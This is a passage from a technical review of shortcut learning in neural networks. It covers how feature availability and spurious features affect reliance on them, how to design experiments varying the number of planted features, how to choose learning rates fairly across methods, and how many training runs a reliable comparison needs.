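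where π is the cluster's share of the data, m the distance of its centre from zero, and V the average variance within clusters. Doubling m has the same effect as quadrupling the share. How much the share matters depends on V. With m = 1 and V = 1, the response is 0.49 for a cluster with 95 percent of the data and 0.05 for one with 5 percent. With V = 0.01, the two responses are 0.99 and 0.83. A rare feature can therefore have nearly as much influence as a common one, but only if examples vary little within the common clusters too, because V is an average over all the data.

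### Predictivity against ease of learning

The dominoes experiments showed that two features can predict the label equally well and still differ in how readily a network uses them. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call this readiness *availability* in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, and they varied it separately from predictivity. They generated data with two noisy features and gave each its own direction in a 100-dimensional input. To make a feature more available, they multiplied it by a larger number.

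Since both features were informative, even the best possible classifier would use both to some degree. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured *shortcut bias*, the network's reliance on the more available feature minus that of the best classifier. When both features were right 90 percent of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. With a large enough difference in availability, they did so even when that feature was right less often than the other. At an availability ratio of 64, networks showed a shortcut bias even when the more available feature was right 85 percent of the time, and the bias was larger in deeper networks.

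Under their definition, copying a feature increases its availability, as does making it larger. In the linear example, k inputs that each equal ay are equivalent to one input of strength a√k. The same mark in 16 places is therefore better described as one feature with four times the strength, rather than as 16 features. To count as distinct, features should at least be able to appear separately and point to different labels.

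Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate rule for a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs (units that output zero for negative inputs). The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's availability and μ measures how far apart its values are in the two classes. A feature that is right 90 percent of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 60 percent of the time has a μ of 0.25. By this rule, the network would be more sensitive to the weaker predictor if that feature were more than about five times as available, which would take about 26 copies of it.

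Linear models had little shortcut bias in these experiments, unlike in the earlier example, probably because the data differ. In the earlier example, the core and added inputs match perfectly, so many combinations of weights fit the training data equally well, and the preference for small weights determines which one the model learns. Hermann and colleagues used noisy features that often disagree, so the data largely determine the weights, and a linear model can compensate for a larger input with a smaller weight.

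They found similar effects in photographs. On Waterbirds, they kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell far more than it would have for the best possible classifier. Accuracy rose again when they made the background less available by enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour.

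Ease of learning also depends on the core task. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) varied the complexity of the boundary between classes in artificial data. A network of fixed size depended more on spurious features as the core task became more complex. For a given task difficulty, larger networks were more robust.

Hidayat found the opposite for size. At N = 8, the small LeNet reached 71.3 percent on the conflicting test set, while two larger networks reached only 13.0 and 26.6 percent. Plausibly, capacity helps with whichever rule is more demanding. That was the core task in the first experiment and the spurious rule in Hidayat's, where a network had to memorise 80 photographs to follow the spurious rule. The comparison between Hidayat's networks is uncertain because they all used the same learning rate and the thesis excluded runs of the larger networks that scored below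 90 percent on test images with the original pairing.

### A design for varying k

The first decision is whether every image contains all k features or only one, because the two linear examples lead to opposite conclusions. The design below assumes that every image contains all k.

The values of k should include zero and be widely spaced. In the linear example, predictions on reversed data fail when k passes 1/a², which is 4 for a strength of 0.5 and 100 for a strength of 0.1. An experimenter rarely knows in advance where a network's threshold lies, so multiplying k at each step is better than adding a constant because it covers a wider range. The experimenter can add more values later where the curve is steep.

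Two series of training sets can separate the effect of the number of added features, k, from the effect of their total signal. In the first series, each feature has the same strength, a, at every k. In the second, a falls as 1/√k, so the total signal, ka², stays constant. The table gives an example for marks of equal size that do not overlap, with strength measured as the change in brightness on a scale from 0 to 255.

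| k | Fixed strength: each mark | Fixed strength: ka² | Fixed total: each mark | Fixed total: ka² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 64 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 8 | 256 | 32 | 4,096 |
| 16 | 8 | 1,024 | 16 | 4,096 |
| 64 | 8 | 4,096 | 8 | 4,096 |

If accuracy on conflicting test images falls in the first series and stays level in the second, total signal is enough to explain the fall. If accuracy also changes in the second, dividing the signal among more features matters too. A deep network may not follow the ka² rule, so a level curve is only a hypothesis to test. The weakest marks must also remain detectable after rounding, cropping and any other image processing, or the second series will end with features that the network never receives.

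For features that are sometimes wrong, the experimenter must also decide whether their errors are independent. If they are, the features' combined predictivity rises with their number, k, as in the majority vote. To prevent this, the experimenter can make all the marks on an image right or wrong together. If they are right with a probability of 60 percent, the marks together predict the label 60 percent of the time at every k. Comparing this series with one that has independent errors shows how much of the effect of adding features comes from pooling their predictions.

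The sets of features should be *nested*, so that the training set with four features contains the two from the previous step. Otherwise a change in accuracy could come from replacing one feature with another. But a single nested series always starts with the same feature, and that choice can affect the results. Zhao and colleagues' curve, for example, would rise or fall at the second step depending on whether it started with the background or the watermark. The experimenter should therefore build nested series from several random orders of the features and report how much the curves differ.

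Each k needs its own control features. Sixty-four marks of 2 × 2 pixels cover a quarter of a 32 × 32 image, and they could lower accuracy even if they had no link to the label. When shuffling marks among the images, the experimenter should move each image's marks as a group, so that the combinations stay the same. In the example above, k = 0 requires one training set, the two series require seven different marked sets, and the controls require another seven. The total is 15 training sets for each learning method and each order of features, before any repeated runs.

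The test sets must stay the same for every k, because a conflicting test set that contained only the features used in training would become harder as k rose. One solution is to put all 64 features into every conflicting test image. Models trained with fewer features will not have seen some of them before, but the models for k = 0 and the control sets show how much that affects the results. A second test set could reverse only the first feature in each order, to show whether models depend on it less as more features are added.

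Finally, the experimenter should report accuracy at every k and on every test set, because the ranking of methods can change with k. Hidayat trained LeNet with two losses, squared error and cross-entropy. On the conflicting test set, squared error led by 33.1 points at N = 8, but cross-entropy led by 2.7 points at N = 64. The gain from combining eight networks was 4.6 points at N = 4 and 17.1 points at N = 8, but it was small from N = 32, where single networks already did well. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives a similarly detailed curve, but varies the share of dog photographs that are patched instead of the number, with a new network for each of 17 shares from 0 to 100 percent.

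A single summary number loses much of this. Hidayat also reports the smallest N at which accuracy exceeds 50 percent, which is 8 for squared error and 16 for cross-entropy. But Hidayat tested only seven values of N, so the true threshold could be anywhere from 5 to 8 for squared error and from 9 to 16 for cross-entropy. The gap between them could therefore be anywhere from 1 to 11 photographs per class.

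## How should learning rates be chosen when methods are compared?

Hidayat's three networks shared one learning rate, or step size, which may suit one method better than another. Suppose that, on a conflicting test set, method A scores 85 percent and method B scores 72 percent at a rate of 0.01, while A scores 70 percent and B scores 88 percent at 0.1. An experimenter who used only 0.01 would find A more robust by 13 points, and one who used only 0.1 would find B more robust by 18. A *sweep*, which trains each method at several rates, would show both results.

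### How much the rate can matter

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, ran such sweeps on many datasets with spurious features. Four of the datasets pair a harder core feature with an easier spurious one:

- Colored MNIST pairs the shape of a digit with its colour.
- Double MNIST pairs a dim digit with a brighter one.
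- MNIST-CIFAR pairs a photograph with a handwritten digit.
- Corrupted CIFAR-10 pairs an object with a type of image damage, such as blur.

The spurious feature matched a wrong class in 2.5 percent of the training images for Colored MNIST and Double MNIST, and usually in 10 percent for the other two. In the test images it was unrelated to the label. The experiments also used two artificial datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, and ordinary image collections without a planted feature.

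Barsbey and colleagues trained a fully connected network, a small convolutional network, three ResNets of different sizes and a Swin Transformer (a type of vision transformer). They trained most of these at a constant learning rate until every training image was classified correctly. They generally averaged over at least three seeds, and they ended each sweep where any run diverged or lost more than 25 percent in test accuracy. The table shows part of their results, with worst-group accuracy for CelebA.

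| Dataset | Network | Range of rates | Lowest accuracy in the sweep | Highest accuracy in the sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Fully connected | 0.001 to 0.5 | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet-50 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Double MNIST | ResNet-50 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Fully connected | 0.001 to 0.01 | 35.2% | 35.4% |
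| MNIST-CIFAR | ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| CelebA | Swin Transformer | 0.0000001 to 0.0001 | 40.9% | 48.2% |

Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate, though the lowest and highest accuracies did not necessarily come from the ends of the range. The gap between the lowest and highest accuracies was 54 points for ResNet-50 on Double MNIST and almost nothing for the fully connected network on MNIST-CIFAR, where the sweep covered only a tenfold range.

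On Colored MNIST, the choice of learning rate could reverse the ranking of the architectures. Comparing each network's lowest accuracy across rates puts the fully connected network first, 17 points ahead of ResNet-50, while comparing their highest accuracies puts it last, 10 points behind ResNet-50.

Networks trained at low learning rates also reached 100 percent accuracy on the training images, so too little training does not explain their poor results. When Barsbey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on Colored MNIST for longer, until the loss was very small, test accuracy hardly changed.

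They propose a different explanation. Early in training, a network learns the easier spurious feature, so it classifies the matching images correctly and the conflicting ones wrongly. A large learning rate makes the weights grow quickly, which makes the network very confident, even in its wrong answers. Cross-entropy penalises confident errors heavily, so the few conflicting images dominate the loss and push the network away from the spurious feature. At a small learning rate this effect is weaker, and the network can memorise the conflicting images while still using the spurious feature for the rest.

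A two-class example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the network follows the spurious feature and scores the class it indicates m higher than the other. The loss is ln(1 + eᵐ) on an image whose label conflicts with the feature and ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) on one whose label matches it. If 2.5 percent of the images conflict, they contribute about 10 percent of the total loss at m = 1 and 95 percent at m = 5.

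Two of their experiments fit this account. For ResNet-18, the peak share of the loss from conflicting images during training correlated strongly with final test accuracy. But the learning rate could have affected both independently, so the correlation does not establish the mechanism. On ordinary CIFAR-10, networks whose learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.001 by step 1,000 kept nearly all the benefit of a constant 0.1. The starting rate may therefore matter more than the final one when the rate changes during training.

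Barsbey and colleagues say that their explanation is incomplete, and they leave the effect of several spurious features to future work. Their results therefore don't show whether large learning rates help more or less as k rises. The proposed mechanism also works only if the spurious feature conflicts with the label in some training images, so it would not operate in a dataset like shiftMNIST, where the mark indicates the correct class in every training image.

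Barsbey and colleagues' results also can't be used to calculate an accuracy drop, because the table has no matching networks trained without the spurious feature. Large learning rates improved accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 too, so part of the gain may be a general improvement. The researchers suggest that this improvement comes from networks relying less on hidden spurious features, such as backgrounds. Their evidence is indirect and consists of estimates of which pixels influenced the predictions.

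Other settings can have similar effects. With ResNet-18 on Colored MNIST, varying the learning rate gave a highest accuracy of 92.2 percent, compared with 91.2 percent for varying momentum (how much of the previous step carries over into the next) and 90.3 percent for varying batch size. Comparing two methods that use the same learning rate but different batch sizes may therefore be unfair.

### The best rate can move with k

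The linear example from the previous section shows how added features can change the range of usable rates. Its core input is y, its k added inputs are each ay, and its weights are w₀ and w. If the loss is half the mean squared error, it equals e²/2, where

e = w₀ + kaw − 1.

One step of gradient descent at rate η changes w₀ by −ηe and each added weight by −ηae. The new error is therefore

[1 − η(1 + ka²)] e.

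The error shrinks only if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, which requires

η < 2/(1 + ka²).

The error shrinks fastest at half this limit, where a single step removes it. The table shows the limit for features of strength 0.5 and how the error changes at a learning rate of 0.5.

| k | ka² | Limit on the rate | Error after each step at a rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | halves |
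| 4 | 1 | 1 | is zero after one step |
| 12 | 3 | 0.5 | changes sign but stays the same size |
| 36 | 9 | 0.2 | changes sign and quadruples |

A rate that works well for small k can therefore make training diverge for large k. If the weights start at zero, the diverging model at k = 36 classifies every clean test input correctly after one step and wrongly after two. An experimenter who stopped after the second step would record an accuracy drop of 100 points, even though training at a stable rate causes no drop in this example.

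The limit marks where training becomes unstable, not where the model changes which feature it uses. Each step changes an added weight *a* times as much as the core weight, so if the weights start at zero, their ratio stays *a* at every learning rate. The benefit Barsbey and colleagues found at large learning rates must come from something the example lacks, such as conflicting images, cross-entropy loss or hidden layers.

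Control features can help identify instability. If the experimenter shuffles all the marks on an image as a group, the learning rate limit at ka² = 9 is 2/9 (about 0.22), almost the same as with the informative features. If training diverges at the same learning rate in both conditions, that suggests instability rather than a learned link with the label.

In a deep network, the curvature of the loss, which is 1 + ka² in the example, changes during training, so there is no simple formula for the limit. In the sweeps of Barsbey and colleagues, the usable range depended on both the network and the data. Their fully connected networks ran at rates up to 0.5 on Colored MNIST but only up to 0.005 on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where ResNet-18 ran at up to 0.5. (The fully connected network for Corrupted CIFAR-10 was also wider.)

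### Three ways to select a rate

After a sweep, the experimenter needs a rule for choosing one learning rate. The rule can use held-out images that contain the training-time features, separate clean images, or the test set itself. In this invented example, each option gives a different rate.

| Rate | Accuracy on held-out images with the features | Accuracy on separate clean images | Accuracy on the test set |
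|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | **99.2%** | 71% | 70% |
| 0.01 | 98.9% | **82%** | 80% |
| 0.1 | 98.1% | 81% | **83%** |

Choosing the learning rate on **held-out images with the features** gives a rate of 0.001 and a test accuracy of 70 percent. This rule shows how well the method would do for a developer who doesn't know that the features are misleading. It is realistic and doesn't use the test set. But the features also predict the label in the held-out images, so the rule can favour models that depend on them.

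*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) gives an example of how uninformative such images can be. In its Squares dataset, the core feature is the brightness of a small square and the spurious feature that of the background. The two features agreed in 98 percent of the 800 training images and 200 validation images. Delzer and Bender trained a ResNet-18 for up to 300 epochs and kept the version with the highest validation accuracy. It scored 97.5 percent on the validation images, 51.1 percent on test images in which the two features were unrelated, and 1.8 percent on the combination of square and background it handled worst. On tissue images from two hospitals, the same procedure gave 99.0 percent on the validation images and 55.3 percent on the test images.

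The rule selected the epoch in these experiments, not the learning rate. The results show that the network could score high accuracy on held-out images while depending on the background. It may have depended on the background throughout training, so the results don't show that a better epoch was available.

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where choosing models by ordinary accuracy would have ruled out models that did better under distribution shift. They retrained the last layer of each of ten pretrained networks to classify tissue images, for 1 to 10 epochs and with ten seeds. For nearly every network, higher accuracy on images like the training data went with lower accuracy on images from another hospital. This trade-off was no longer visible when they pooled all the networks and plotted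 only the models trained for 10 epochs. On Waterbirds, the epochs with the highest ordinary accuracy also differed from those with the highest worst-group accuracy.

Teney and colleagues found inverse relationships between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift on four of the five other datasets they tried. Keeping only the model with the highest ordinary accuracy discards the models that would reveal such a trade-off. Teney and colleagues varied epochs, seeds and training methods, not learning rates, but the same problem can arise with any setting. They recommend tracking several measures of performance.

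Wiles and colleagues also selected most of their models on held-out data from the training distribution. They tried learning rates of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 for most methods, but only 0.0001 for two, and chose the best setting separately for each of five seeds. Some methods had additional settings, giving 12 or 16 combinations, but computing capacity limited the sweep to eight models per seed. The search was therefore less complete for some methods than for others, and they acknowledge that finding the best results would require much larger sweeps.

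For two datasets, they compared this rule with choosing the learning rate using images from hospitals or camera locations absent from the training data. The methods' relative performance was similar under both rules, and neither rule consistently gave higher accuracy. But this experiment tested unfamiliar hospitals and locations, so the choice of validation data may still matter when the training data contain a spurious correlation.

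Choosing the learning rate on **separate clean images** gives a rate of 0.01 in the invented example, and a test accuracy of 80 percent. This rule measures how well the method could do for a developer who has some trustworthy data for tuning. The images must not appear in the test set, and every method must be tuned on the same ones. An experimenter who wants the choice of rate to reflect dependence on the marks should also set aside some images with conflicting marks.

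These validation sets need to be large enough. When Delzer and Bender tuned methods for correcting their networks, they averaged accuracy over the four combinations of class and spurious feature, which gives rare combinations the same weight as common ones. But in most of their datasets a rare combination had only two validation images, so one image could change the average by 12.5 points. One method removes the spurious feature from a chosen layer of the network. On a dataset of faces labelled by hair colour, validation accuracy was highest when this method was applied at layer 1, but test accuracy was highest at layer 6.

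**Choosing on the test set itself** gives a rate of 0.1 and an accuracy of 83 percent. This is the method's best result among the rates tried, which is useful as an upper limit. It overestimates performance on new images, because the best score in a sweep is partly luck. Suppose every rate has a true accuracy of 80 percent and the test set contains 1,000 images. Each score then has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the errors were independent, the highest score would on average be about 1.1 points too high with three rates and 1.9 points too high with ten. Scores on the same test images tend to rise and fall together, which reduces this bias, while variation between runs increases it.

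The bias also favours whichever method has more settings to try. Selecting on the test set uses knowledge of how the features will behave after training, which a developer normally lacks. An experimenter with only one clean dataset can split it at random, choose the learning rate on one part and report accuracy on the other.

### A procedure for tuning

Every method should have the same tuning budget, measured in trained models or in computing time. If one method has an extra setting, the experimenter can try the same number of random combinations of settings for each method instead of trying every combination. Delzer and Bender searched extensively over the settings of two correction methods but kept a single learning rate for two others. The method that most often ranked first used its published settings, so unequal tuning can't explain their whole ranking, but it makes the order of the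 remaining methods less certain.

The experimenter should run the sweep at every k, including k = 0, and on the control sets. Successive rates should differ by a constant factor, for example 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, with intermediate values where accuracy changes quickly. With five rates, the previous section's 15 training sets require 75 models per method for each order of features, not counting repeated runs. The range should suit the optimizer, since a rate that is small for SGD can be very large for Adam.

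If the best learning rate is at an edge of the range tested, the range is too narrow. For example, if 0.1 is both the highest rate tested and the best, the experimenter should try 0.3, then 1, and keep increasing the rate until accuracy falls or training diverges. All methods should get the same additional runs, so that their tuning budgets stay equal. The results should include runs that diverge, because leaving them out would make an unstable method look better than it is.

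A new learning rate can be chosen for each k without breaking the training-only design, as long as the whole tuning procedure counts as part of the learning method and the candidate rates and selection rule are the same at every k. The accuracy drop is then the one a developer would see if they tuned again whenever the data changed. The drop at a fixed rate is also informative, and it can be calculated from models already trained in the sweep.

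Suppose the learning rate selected at k = 0 is 0.1, which gives 94 percent accuracy. At k = 16, the same rate gives 70 percent, and a newly selected rate of 0.01 gives 82 percent. Accuracy drops 24 points without retuning and 12 points with it, so half of the 24-point drop comes from keeping a rate that no longer suits the data.

The report should plot accuracy at every learning rate tested, with one curve for each method and value of k, and mark the selected rate on each curve. If one method's lowest accuracy is above another's highest, no choice among these rates can reverse their order. If the ranges overlap, the order may depend on the selection rule, and readers can check whether a different rule would have changed it.

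### The case for default settings

An experimenter could avoid this work by judging each method at its default settings, so that each training set needs only one learning rate. Many users never tune a method, and one that works only after a long search is less useful to them. Because anyone can look up the defaults, the experimenter also has less room to favour a preferred method.

These are good reasons to include the default rate in every sweep, but weaker reasons to use it alone, because a default is chosen for particular data and networks. The developers of a new method may have chosen its default on datasets much like those in the comparison, while an older method's default may come from a different task. Barsbey and colleagues argue that ordinary SGD has no single default behaviour, because its robustness varied so much with the learning rate. They recommend ordinary training at a large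 rate as a baseline for new methods.

A default learning rate is especially unreliable when k varies. In the linear example, a default of 0.5 would be ideal at k = 4 but would make training diverge at k = 36. A comparison at that rate would show what happens to users who never change it, but would show little about how much the added features themselves disturb learning. If the methods rank differently at the defaults than after tuning, the report should include both rankings, because people who tune should then choose a different method from people who don't.

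## How many training runs does a reliable comparison need?

One learning method can give very different results from run to run, as one of the dominoes experiments showed. A single run of each method is therefore rarely enough to distinguish a difference between two methods from this variation. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, simulated comparisons using the variation they had measured on five tasks. Comparing one run per method indicated an improvement in about 10 percent of the cases where there was none, and missed about 75 percent of the meaningful improvements.

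### What varies between runs

A random seed is a number that determines the random choices a program makes. A training-only experiment involves at least four kinds of random choice.

| Source of variation | What changes | Can two methods share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | the numbers a network starts from | only with the same architecture |
| Data order | the sequence of training examples | yes, if they use the same batch size |
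| Marked examples | which training examples receive the feature | yes |
| Choice of features | which marks, colours or positions the experimenter draws | yes |

Bouthillier and colleagues varied one source of randomness at a time, with 200 seeds for each. Drawing new training and test examples caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the data order. However, the limited size of the test set would by itself produce about as much variance as drawing new data did, so the choice of training examples may matter less when the test set is fixed.

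Fixing some of the random choices does not necessarily make results more stable. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained small ResNets on CIFAR-10 thousands of times. After 64 epochs, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.160 percentage points when the initial weights, data order and random image changes all varied, and 0.158 when only the initial weights did. Multiplying one initial weight by 1.001 had almost the same effect as changing every seed. After 128 epochs, networks that differed only in that weight disagreed on 5.14 percent of test images, compared with 5.19 percent for networks with different seeds.

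The choice of features is easy to overlook because experimenters often draw the features once and use them in every run. Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022) studied a similar problem in *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The task was to recognise images from classes absent from the training data, and the experimenter chose at random which classes to leave out. Results varied between draws and between seeds for the same draw. The researchers evaluated five methods 1,000 times on each dataset. When they repeatedly picked five evaluations per method at random and compared the averages, three of the methods each had a substantial chance of coming first.

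Suppose that accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 4 points between draws of the planted features, and 3 points between runs with the same features. The average of 20 runs spread evenly over F draws then has a standard error of

√(4²/F + 3²/20).

This is 4.1 points if all 20 runs use the same features, 1.9 points with five draws of the features, and 1.1 points with a new draw for every run. Twenty runs with one set of features can give a precise result for those features but little evidence about others of the same kind.

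### Error from a finite test set

More runs can't remove the error from having a limited number of test examples. For an accuracy of p on N independent examples, its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/N), which is 0.3 percentage points for 90 percent accuracy on 10,000 examples. Averaging over a thousand runs gives a precise estimate of the average accuracy on those 10,000 examples, but the accuracy on other examples of the same kind could still easily differ by a few tenths of a point.

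Part of this error cancels when two methods share a test set, because an image that is hard for both lowers both scores. Suppose two models are equally accurate and exactly one of them is right on 4 percent of the 10,000 images. The standard error of the difference between their scores is then 0.2 points, compared with 0.42 points on separate samples.

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, point out that a particular test set may happen to suit one method better than the other. This advantage does not shrink with more runs or show up in the spread between them, but a larger test set reduces it. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend randomly splitting the data into training and test sets several times. An experimenter can do this within a training-only design by drawing a new split for each repetition, provided that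 both methods and every value of k use the same split within that repetition.

Experimenters should not add the test-set error to the observed spread when planning the number of runs. Knopov and Shvai examined 25 language models tested on the same 872 sentences. The formula above predicted 3.6 times the variance they observed between runs, because all 25 models were right about the same 82 percent of sentences. Adding the two variances would have meant doing 20 runs per method when 5 were enough.

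### A formula for the number of runs

Let s be the standard deviation between runs, and suppose that it is the same for both methods. With n independent runs per method, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of s√(2/n). In a test at the usual 5 percent level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen 80 percent of the time, the true difference d must be a further 0.84 standard errors away. Setting d = (1.96 + 0.84) s√(2/n) and solving for n gives

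n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² s²/d².

The table shows the number of runs per method.

| Spread between runs (s) | To detect 5 points | To detect 3 points | To detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3 | 7 | 16 |
| 5 points | 16 | 44 | 98 |
| 10 points | 63 | 175 | 392 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. The smallest run counts are too low, because the formula treats s as known. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies the same formula to language models trained by reinforcement learning, where the spread was also about 5 points. Few published comparisons use anywhere near 98 runs per method, so most could not reliably detect a 2-point difference with this much spread.

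Here n is the number of training runs, not test examples. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) says of its own experiments that 200 evaluation questions do not provide 200 independent training seeds.

Comparing accuracy drops takes more runs than comparing accuracies because it involves four averages, one for each method with and without the added features. If accuracy has a spread of 5 points across runs in all four conditions, detecting a 5-point difference between the drops takes 32 runs per condition. Models trained on unmodified data often vary much less. If their spread is 1 point, 17 runs per condition are enough.

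The experimenter also needs an estimate of s, and three runs give a very poor one. If accuracies follow a normal distribution, the true spread could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the spread measured from three runs. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about ten seeds. Even ten runs can miss rare failures, because they have about a 60 percent chance of including none of the worst 5 percent of seeds. Knopov and Shvai analysed 1,000 small networks trained on CIFAR-10 with identical settings. The standard deviation was 1.4 points, but the worst network was 8 points below the median.

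In simulations with these networks, Knopov and Shvai used five pilot runs per method to decide how many runs they needed to test whether two methods were practically equal. The tests were planned to succeed 80 percent of the time but succeeded only 60 to 66 percent, because the variance estimated from the pilot runs was often too low. Planning with an upper confidence limit for the variance raised the success rate to 78 to 80 percent.

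### Pairing runs by seed

If both methods use the same 20 seeds, the experimenter can subtract one accuracy from the other for each seed and analyse the 20 differences. Anything that raises or lowers both accuracies equally then cancels. The number of pairs needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² s_D²/d²,

where s_D is the standard deviation of the differences. If both methods have spread s and their results have correlation r, then s_D² = 2s²(1 − r). At r = 0 this is the formula for independent groups. At r = 0.5 it halves the number of runs.

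Pairing helps when the seed controls something that affects both methods in the same way, such as which features the experimenter draws. In the example with standard deviations of 4 and 3 points, the total standard deviation is 5 points. If the choice of features affected both methods equally, the correlation r would be 16/25, and detecting a 5-point difference would take about 6 pairs of runs instead of 16 runs per method.

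Sharing only the initial weights and data order may not make a comparison any more reliable, since Jordan found that a tiny change at the start of training can lead to a very different network. Knopov and Shvai compared two ways of training the same type of model. The models' scores for test images had a correlation of 0.878 when the seeds matched and 0.876 when they differed, so matching the seeds made no apparent difference, though there were only two runs per method.

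Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, audited a three-seed comparison in XLand-MiniGrid, a simulated grid world where an agent had to find and pick up a ball. A network with memory had beaten a smaller one without memory by 17 to 42 points. Reveron-Fonseca trained both networks with 30 shared seeds and found an average gap of 25 points. Given the spread of the paired differences, three seeds could support only a gap of about 20 points or more. A 10-point gap needed 11 seeds, and a 5-point gap needed 43.

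Pairing hardly helped. The two networks had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points, so independent runs would have needed about 45 seeds per method to detect a 5-point gap. Running extra seeds also did not show what caused the gap. In a follow-up experiment, a network without memory that received the current time step as an input came within 3.3 points of the one with memory.

Some tests cannot give a significant result with very few pairs of runs. A sign test uses only which method did better on each seed. *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) notes that with three seeds, the two-sided p-value is at least 0.25, even if the same method wins every time. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six seeds.

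### Runs that either succeed or fail

The average score across runs can be far from the score of every individual run. For example, if 23 networks score 100 percent on a conflicting test set and 7 score zero, the average is 77 percent. In such cases, the share of runs that succeed is more informative.

Chou and Hoang (2026) used this measure in *When Data Imbalance Helps*. They trained small transformers to say whether the sum of a sequence of five integers was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even, which matched the correct answer in 50, 70 or 90 percent of the training sequences. The shortcut was wrong in all 2,048 test sequences. They tested each network every 100 epochs and counted the run as a success if the network classified every test sequence correctly at any of these checks. They used 30 seeds per setting in their four main tasks and 10 in an easier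 variant.

| Network | Successes, shortcut right 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | 10 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 2 layers, 1 head | 3 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 0 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

A stronger shortcut hurt the smallest network but helped the two larger ones. Chou and Hoang suggest that once the larger networks have learned the shortcut, the few sequences that contradict it dominate training. Barsbey and colleagues gave a similar explanation for large learning rates. The effect of network size was less consistent. In a task with three classes, a one-layer network succeeded more often than any two-layer network.

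Thirty seeds are plenty to distinguish 0 successes from 23, but not 16 from 23. If one and two heads were equally good, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 10 percent of the time. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of runs per method is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)².

It takes about 90 training runs per method to distinguish a method that succeeds in 50 percent of runs from one that succeeds in 70 percent. With only 30 runs each, the second method would have to succeed about 82 percent of the time to be distinguishable from the first.

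The success rate also depends on how success is defined. When Chou and Hoang increased weight decay, 21 of 30 networks with two layers and two heads still reached a perfect score at the 90 percent setting, but 15 of those 21 later reverted to the shortcut. The success rate was therefore 70 percent by the original definition and 20 percent if only lasting success counts.

Turning a graded score into a yes-or-no result loses information if the runs do not split into two groups. Reveron-Fonseca also recorded whether each agent had "acquired" the task, meaning that its success rate passed a threshold twice in a row. Detecting a 10-point difference in this measure would take 93 seeds, compared with 11 for the success rate. The agents acted partly at random, and repeating the evaluations changed the yes-or-no result for 8 of 30 networks.

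Reporting only the median can hide runs that did much worse than the rest. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) trained networks to tell whether two objects in an image were identical, and tested them on unfamiliar types of object. They reported medians over five seeds. One seed did much worse than the others for their best vision transformer, and two did for their best ResNet. If a method fails 40 percent of the time, the median of five runs will still be the score of a successful run about two-thirds of the time. Plotting every run avoids this problem.

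### Do lucky seeds stay lucky?

If some seeds produce better networks, an experimenter could train many and keep the best. Jordan tested whether a network's advantage carries over to new images by training 60,000 networks and splitting the CIFAR-10 test set into two halves. On the full test set, the best and worst networks trained for 64 epochs differed by 1.4 percentage points in accuracy. The networks in the top quarter on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, because they had mostly been right about a few more borderline images by chance. Jordan estimated that accuracy on all images of this kind had a standard deviation of 0.033 points between runs, compared with about 0.15 points on the test set.

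Two exceptions matter for experiments with spurious features. Networks trained for only four epochs had real differences in accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. Networks also differed more when the test images came from a different distribution than the training images. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18s on ImageNet and estimated a standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet images, but 0.18 to 0.26 points on three collections with a shifted distribution, one of them made up of sketches.

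A spread measured on a clean test set may therefore be far too small for planning a comparison on a conflicting one, so the experimenter should estimate s separately for each test set. The learning rate can also affect s. In Jordan's CIFAR-10 experiments, doubling the learning rate from its best value raised the estimated variance in accuracy on new images about fivefold.

### Best models and families of models

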